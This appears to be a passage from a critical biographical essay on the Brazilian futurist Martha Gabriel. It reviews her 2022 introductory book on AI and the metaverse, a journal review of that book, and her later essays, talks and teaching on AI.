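In 2015 Barbosa introduced Gabriel as a writer, consultant and speaker on digital marketing, innovation and education. The author's note to her essay that year and the biography in Voitto's summary of the first edition describe her similarly. The 4.events profile presents her as a "futurist" from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a research and training organisation in Palo Alto, California. That profile uses the robot book's new subtitle, so it dates from 2021 or later. She most likely changed her professional title between the two editions and probably took the IFTF training in those years too, but the profile doesn't give a date or name a course.

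The Institute for the Future offers more than one course. Its introductory course, Foresight Essentials, lasts three days. The institute advertised one in-person session at a standard price of $6,500, with discounts for non-profit organisations, teachers and government staff. A longer practitioner programme has six sessions. The institute says participants bring or develop a project, refine the plan in a 25-minute coaching session, and discuss it with one another before "graduation". Either course would be professional training in methods for thinking about the future, much smaller in scale than Gabriel's master's or doctorate.

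By 2024 a Twilio conference profile listed her as "Futurist, FutureNOW Strategies CEO, & Author", with no mention of marketing. According to the abstract of her talk there, *Leading the Future* (Twilio, 2024), people could plan in a straight line when change was slow, but now that it is fast they need techniques for picturing several scenarios and then choosing and creating the future that suits them best.

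This is fairly close to her marketing books, in which a company had to study its environment before choosing a strategy. It also fits the end of *Você, eu e os robôs*, where Gabriel writes that the only certainty left is that there are no more certainties. That belief is a good reason to work with several scenarios and to be wary of a single figure such as 47% of jobs in 10 to 15 years.

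## The artificial intelligence book, teaching at PUC-SP and talks, 2022 to 2026

Gabriel and her publisher finished the text of *Inteligência Artificial* (Gabriel, 2022) on 27 May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book is a short introduction for people who know nothing about AI (the "zero" in the subtitle), with 127 pages before the bibliography. *Inteligência artificial* (Almeida, 2026), a review in the Brazilian science education journal ENCITEC, goes through it chapter by chapter. The reviewer, Carlos Wellington Leite de Almeida, is a federal auditor with doctorates in administration and maritime studies, so he is close to the educated outsider Gabriel was writing for.

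### Beginning, middle and no end

The first two chapters cover history. Gabriel distinguishes evolution from revolution, which is faster and deeper, and from disruption, which breaks with the logic by which the world worked. She lists nine disruptive technologies, including AI, blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing. As in the robot book, she argues that change is speeding up. Hunting and gathering lasted millions of years, farming thousands, industry hundreds and the information age tens, and the "cognitive era" began only a few years ago. The cognitive era doesn't support this pattern, since any era looks short to people living at its start.

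The second chapter, "Beginning, Middle and No End", is the longest in the book at 36 pages. It covers two schools of AI research. Symbolists wrote logical rules for a machine to follow, while connectionists built networks loosely modelled on the brain, which learn from examples. A symbolist's spam filter might contain a rule about the word "lottery", while a connectionist's would derive its criteria from thousands of messages that people had marked as spam. According to Almeida, Gabriel thinks the two schools have now merged. That is generous to the symbolists, because the best-known systems of recent years are neural networks, though many can use symbolic tools such as calculators.

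Near the end of the chapter, Gabriel spends about a page on the human brain and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. She had therefore noticed the technology behind ChatGPT, but she gave it little space and put the metaverse on the cover.

### Mind and body

The middle part, just over half the book, uses an analogy between an AI and a person. The AI's mind is how it processes information, its body is what it acts with, and its soul is the safety and ethics that ought to govern it.

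Gabriel defines intelligence as a system's capacity to process information, learn and modify itself to get better results when solving problems or reaching goals. The definition covers people, animals and machines, but excludes a pocket calculator, which processes information but doesn't learn. She also uses psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, listing nine, including musical and interpersonal intelligence. The theory tends to be more popular with teachers than with psychologists. She defines AI as the area of computer science concerned with machines that can imitate human intelligence.

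These two definitions don't quite match. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins learns from data and solves a problem that nobody could solve just by thinking, so it is intelligent by the first definition, but it hardly imitates anyone. The first definition is better, and Gabriel needs it for what comes next, because a machine can't become more intelligent than people merely by imitating them.

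She divides AI into three levels. Narrow AI handles a particular kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. General AI would match people across all intellectual work, and superintelligence would exceed them. In her account, the technological singularity begins when AI reaches the human level. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as expected.

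Ray Kurzweil, whose thirty exponential steps Gabriel had borrowed in 2015, put the singularity later than she did. He predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, which would give people sixteen years to prepare between the two, while Gabriel's timetable has no such gap.

The following chapter explains how the artificial mind works. Machine learning lets a computer learn a task without anyone programming each step. One way to do this is with artificial neural networks, which are inspired by biological ones. Deep learning uses these networks on very complex problems. Data mining is the search for patterns in large amounts of data.

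Gabriel then turns to bodies, on the grounds that real intelligence combines thinking with acting. She sorts artificial beings into four groups by appearance:

- Robots have wholly artificial bodies that do not look human, like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.
- Bots are programs with no physical form, although an avatar may represent them on a screen. Her example is ALICE, an early chatbot.
- Androids are synthetic beings in human form. Gabriel calls the female ones gynoids.
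- Cyborgs combine living and mechanical parts, like Darth Vader.

The grouping is easy to remember, but it mixes what a thing looks like with what it is made of. A cyborg could look exactly like a human being. The cyborg category is also narrower than Gabriel's cybridism, which includes anyone who feels incomplete without a phone. ChatGPT would be a bot, so the kind of AI most people now use belongs to the only group without a body.

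### Soul: safety, ethics and three kinds of bias

Gabriel uses the "soul" of AI to mean responsible AI, the field that tries to keep AI systems centred on people. She divides it into three parts. A system should be robust and efficient, so it works reliably. It should be explainable, so a person refused a loan, for instance, can find out why. It should be ethical, moral and legal. The first two parts take up at most about a page each, and the third fills nearly all the rest of a fourteen-page chapter. Almeida observes that Gabriel deals mainly with what AI should not do.

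Much of this concerns bias, which Gabriel traces to three sources. A hypothetical program that shortlists job applicants can illustrate all of them:

1. Data bias comes from what goes into the system. If the company has mostly hired men and the program learns from its past decisions, it may mark women down.
2. Algorithm bias comes from how the system processes the data. If the program minimises its average error, it can do well overall while judging a small group of applicants badly, because they barely affect the average.
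3. Human bias comes from the preferences and beliefs of the developers. One who thinks that graduates of a certain university make better employees may give them extra points.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better records would help with the first problem but would not affect the developer's extra points. In practice the sources overlap, because people also decide which data to collect and which error to minimise.

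Gabriel discusses the combined effect of all three under the heading of technological amplification of risks. A biased hiring program can do more harm than one prejudiced manager because it can affect applicants to every company that buys it. Her examples of risky technologies are social media, facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video of real people), brain-computer interfaces and voice interfaces. She had presented voice interfaces almost entirely as an opportunity when she made *Voice Mosaic*.

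The chapter ends with the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Gabriel uses it to show how hard such decisions are. Almeida's bibliography includes a critique called *Why the moral machine is a monster*, but he does not go into its argument.

### The metaverse and Society 5.0

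The metaverse takes up half of the subtitle but only seven pages. Gabriel presents it as the latest stage of something old, starting from the noosphere, a concept she credits to the scientist Vladimir Vernadsky and the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In her version, people lay a conceptual reality of countries, laws and money over the physical one of rivers and mountains. A border exists only because people agree that it does, yet it can stop a traveller as effectively as a river. She defines the metaverse, which adds a digital layer, as a hazy environment that surrounds people, mixes the physical and digital worlds, and draws on both to create powerful personal experiences.

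This is much broader than a virtual room that people enter with a headset. Phone directions that update as a driver moves would seem to qualify. Gabriel's idea is broad enough that the failure of particular products, such as the Meta meeting service in which she had presented *Trends* that April, would not refute it. But if the metaverse is already everywhere, it is hard to say what would count as the rise she promises in the title of this part.

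She then turns to Society 5.0, a term she takes from Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan. It refers to a "super smart" society, the fifth stage of civilisation after the hunting, agricultural, industrial and information societies. Gabriel also calls it the Smart World, and expects physical and digital reality to merge in it. Her phrase *admirável Smart World* plays on *Admirável Mundo Novo*, the Portuguese title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Huxley's novel is a warning about a society that technology has made comfortable and unfree, but Gabriel ends her book hopefully, inviting readers to help build a Smart World that is safe, ethical and centred on humanity.

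### Will AI surpass the brain?

According to Almeida, Gabriel argues in the history chapters that AI will not surpass the human brain. The steam engine and then the combustion engine completely replaced animals as a source of power, but she thinks AI is different because the brain has qualities that nothing can match. She therefore expects people and machines to keep evolving together, which is why she gives the digital revolution no end.

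That is hard to reconcile with her discussion of superintelligence and the singularity a few pages later. She could be describing superintelligence as a theoretical category without expecting anyone to build it, but then the singularity would be theoretical too, and she would have less reason to warn readers about it.

She could also mean that AI will surpass the brain in some respects but never in all of them. This fits her remark, which Almeida reports, that the brain is not always better than a machine at thinking, for instance when there is a lot of information to handle. But this is a much weaker claim, and her own comparison with animals counts against it. Engines replaced horses because they were better at pulling things, even though no engine can heal its own wounds, feed itself on grass or reproduce as a horse can.

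Cybridism suggests another answer, that people who combine with AI will stay ahead of AI alone, but chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a good player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that the human partner adds little or nothing.

The claim has turned out to be a poor forecast about intellectual work. Machines now outdo skilled people at many more tasks than they did in 2022. Less than two years after finishing the book, Gabriel herself wrote that computers now speak human language, often better than humans do. People may still have qualities that machines lack, such as a life of their own to care about. These are reasons to value people, but they do not show that people will remain the better thinkers.

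### Almeida's verdict

Almeida praises the book for being up to date, clear and simple. He recommends it to new students and to experienced researchers from other fields who are starting to work with AI. He particularly likes the treatment of robotics, which he thinks Gabriel simplifies without losing substance.

He praises the book as up to date partly because he mistakenly dates it to 2024. The catalogue record printed in the book gives 2022. The ISBN is the same, so he probably had a later printing of the first edition. Readers who expect a 2024 book to cover ChatGPT will instead find a page on GPT-3.

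Almeida criticizes Gabriel for only touching on ethics, naming the biases and the Moral Machine without discussing where human authority should end and a machine's begin. He also criticizes her for writing as if AI had no limits, for example when she calls the possible combinations of human and artificial bodies and minds unlimited. He asks whether technical limits are enough or society should also set ethical ones, but he does not propose any.

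He also offers the defence that Gabriel wrote the book for beginners, makes this clear from the first pages, and can reasonably leave the deeper questions for later reading. This defence answers the first criticism fairly well, since 14 pages out of 127 is a respectable share for ethics in an introduction. It answers the second less well, because beginners are the least able to tell that "unlimited" is an exaggeration, and a sentence or two of caution would not have made the book any harder.

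### Language after ChatGPT

*Inteligência artificial e a comunicação sem limites* ("Artificial Intelligence and Unlimited Communication") (Gabriel, 2024), a short essay in the University of São Paulo journal *Organicom*, covers the subject that the book had just missed. Gabriel wrote that AI had existed for seven decades but was mostly confined to laboratories for most of that time. From about 2010, faster computers and abundant data made it useful to business, though companies still needed specialists to run it. ChatGPT removed that barrier in November 2022, because anyone could use it by talking to it.

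She describes this as a reversal, in which people used to learn the machine's language, first zeros and ones and then programming languages such as Fortran and Pascal, and now the machine has learned theirs. Her account leaves out the decades in which most people used computers by clicking on things, but it follows naturally from her early work. Callers to *Voice Mosaic* could also speak to a computer, though only by following a dialogue that Gabriel had written in advance.

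In the rest of the essay, Gabriel cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of language are the limits of the world. She says AI systems are also learning the languages of animals, brain activity and even dreams, which makes human reach virtually infinite. She calls language the human "operating system" and thinks it is getting an upgrade that may lead to the greatest cognitive revolution in history.

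Wittgenstein's remark doesn't support this very well. He was concerned with what can be said and thought at all, and a translation only puts a message into words the listener already has. If a program decoded whale calls, people would learn whatever part of them could be expressed in Portuguese or English. That might be fascinating, but it would not by itself enlarge what people can think.

Steiw's *Como a IA está acelerando as transformações no mundo das startups* reports on a class that Gabriel gave in June 2024 with two other speakers at Insper, a São Paulo business school. Gabriel put biased data first among the problems of using AI, followed by security and privacy. She advised companies not to share sensitive data until a platform guaranteed that the data would remain theirs.

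Her most striking claim there was that the value in mental work is now moving to the prompt, the instruction a person gives to an AI. She compared this to factories replacing craftsmen, when value moved from making the product to owning the patent, the design and the production system. She said people had already begun to register prompts instead of the finished work.

The first half of this is persuasive, since a text or picture that anyone can generate in seconds will not sell for much. But the value seems unlikely to lie in the prompt, which is far easier to copy than a factory and takes less skill to write as models get better at interpreting vague requests. Rodrigo Amantea, who runs Insper's innovation centre, made a related point at the same event when he predicted that a start-up would last six months if its clients could easily build its product themselves.

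Gabriel also expected start-ups to lose some of their advantage in speed, because large companies can now use the same generative AI tools without hiring big teams. She thought a few firms would probably come to dominate, as they had on the internet. She quoted the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly's line that machines are for answers and humans are for questions, and again recommended critical thinking, along with collaboration, negotiation and communication.

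### Teaching, columns and futurism

Almeida writes that Gabriel is responsible for the course Advanced Seminars in Artificial Intelligence at PUC-SP, and the 4.events profile also lists her as a teacher of AI to postgraduates there. Both use the word *pós-graduação*, which can refer to a *lato sensu* course or to a master's or doctorate, so it is unclear which her students are taking. Seminars usually involve reading and discussion rather than programming, which would suit her background, but neither source describes the syllabus.

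The profile also lists her as a columnist for the Brazilian editions of *MIT Sloan Management Review* and *MIT Technology Review*, and as Brazilian ambassador for Geek Girls LatAm. Writing for the magazines does not make her a member of MIT's staff. She does not have a doctorate from MIT either, although a quick reading of Almeida's note on the author might suggest that she does.

Much of her other work is about preparing for the future. *Liderando o Futuro* ("Leading the Future") (Gabriel, 2023) is for professionals and managers who want to stay relevant in a fast-changing market. The publisher's description opens with a warning that the future does not forgive the unprepared. It lists the book's topics as futurism, trends, innovation, agility, critical thinking and "strategic ambidexterity", a management term for running today's business well while developing tomorrow's.

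The book has the same title as her 2024 talk for Twilio. By then she was running a company called FutureNOW Strategies. It may be her earlier consulting firm under another name, but her speaker profile has no details about its history, staff or clients.

### Fear, risk and regulation

Gabriel has given seven TEDx talks, according to the 4.events profile. TEDx events are local conferences that volunteers organise under licence from TED, the American series of short talks. Her talk at TEDxObjetivoSorocaba, in the state of São Paulo, is about the fear of AI. Briefy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the talk, outlines it but is not reliable for her wording. The summary gives no date, but the talk probably came after ChatGPT's release, since she discusses AI that has mastered language.

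She treats fear as a useful emotion that helps people protect themselves and learn. People who are afraid of AI, she says, tend to run away from it, fight it or freeze. Her example of fighting is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution. She recommends understanding, education and gradual experimentation instead. She says that AI can serve good or evil, but can become a "superpower" for people who think critically.

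This is good advice for someone who is nervous about opening a chatbot, but it assumes that fear comes mainly from ignorance. The Luddites are an awkward example of that, because many were skilled workers who understood the machines well enough to see the threat to their wages. Knowledge does not always reassure people about AI either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about their dangers.

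Gabriel has said less about dangers on that scale. Almeida's list of the risks in her book does not include loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an advanced system. Neither the *Organicom* essay nor Steiw's report of her remarks at Insper mentions it. The robot book ends with a superintelligence that leaves material existence behind and threatens no one. She may discuss extreme risk more in her columns or in the AI book's few pages on superintelligence, but it is not a prominent theme of her work.

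Gabriel also does not appear to have taken a public position on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, although she speaks so often that she may well have commented on it somewhere. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that it was due to return to the agenda of the Chamber of Deputies, along with a government bill to create a national system for regulating and governing AI. The newspaper warned that the law could undermine the legal certainty it was supposed to provide. Gabriel's principle that AI should be ethical, moral and legal does not settle that dispute, because the Chamber still has to decide what the law will require.
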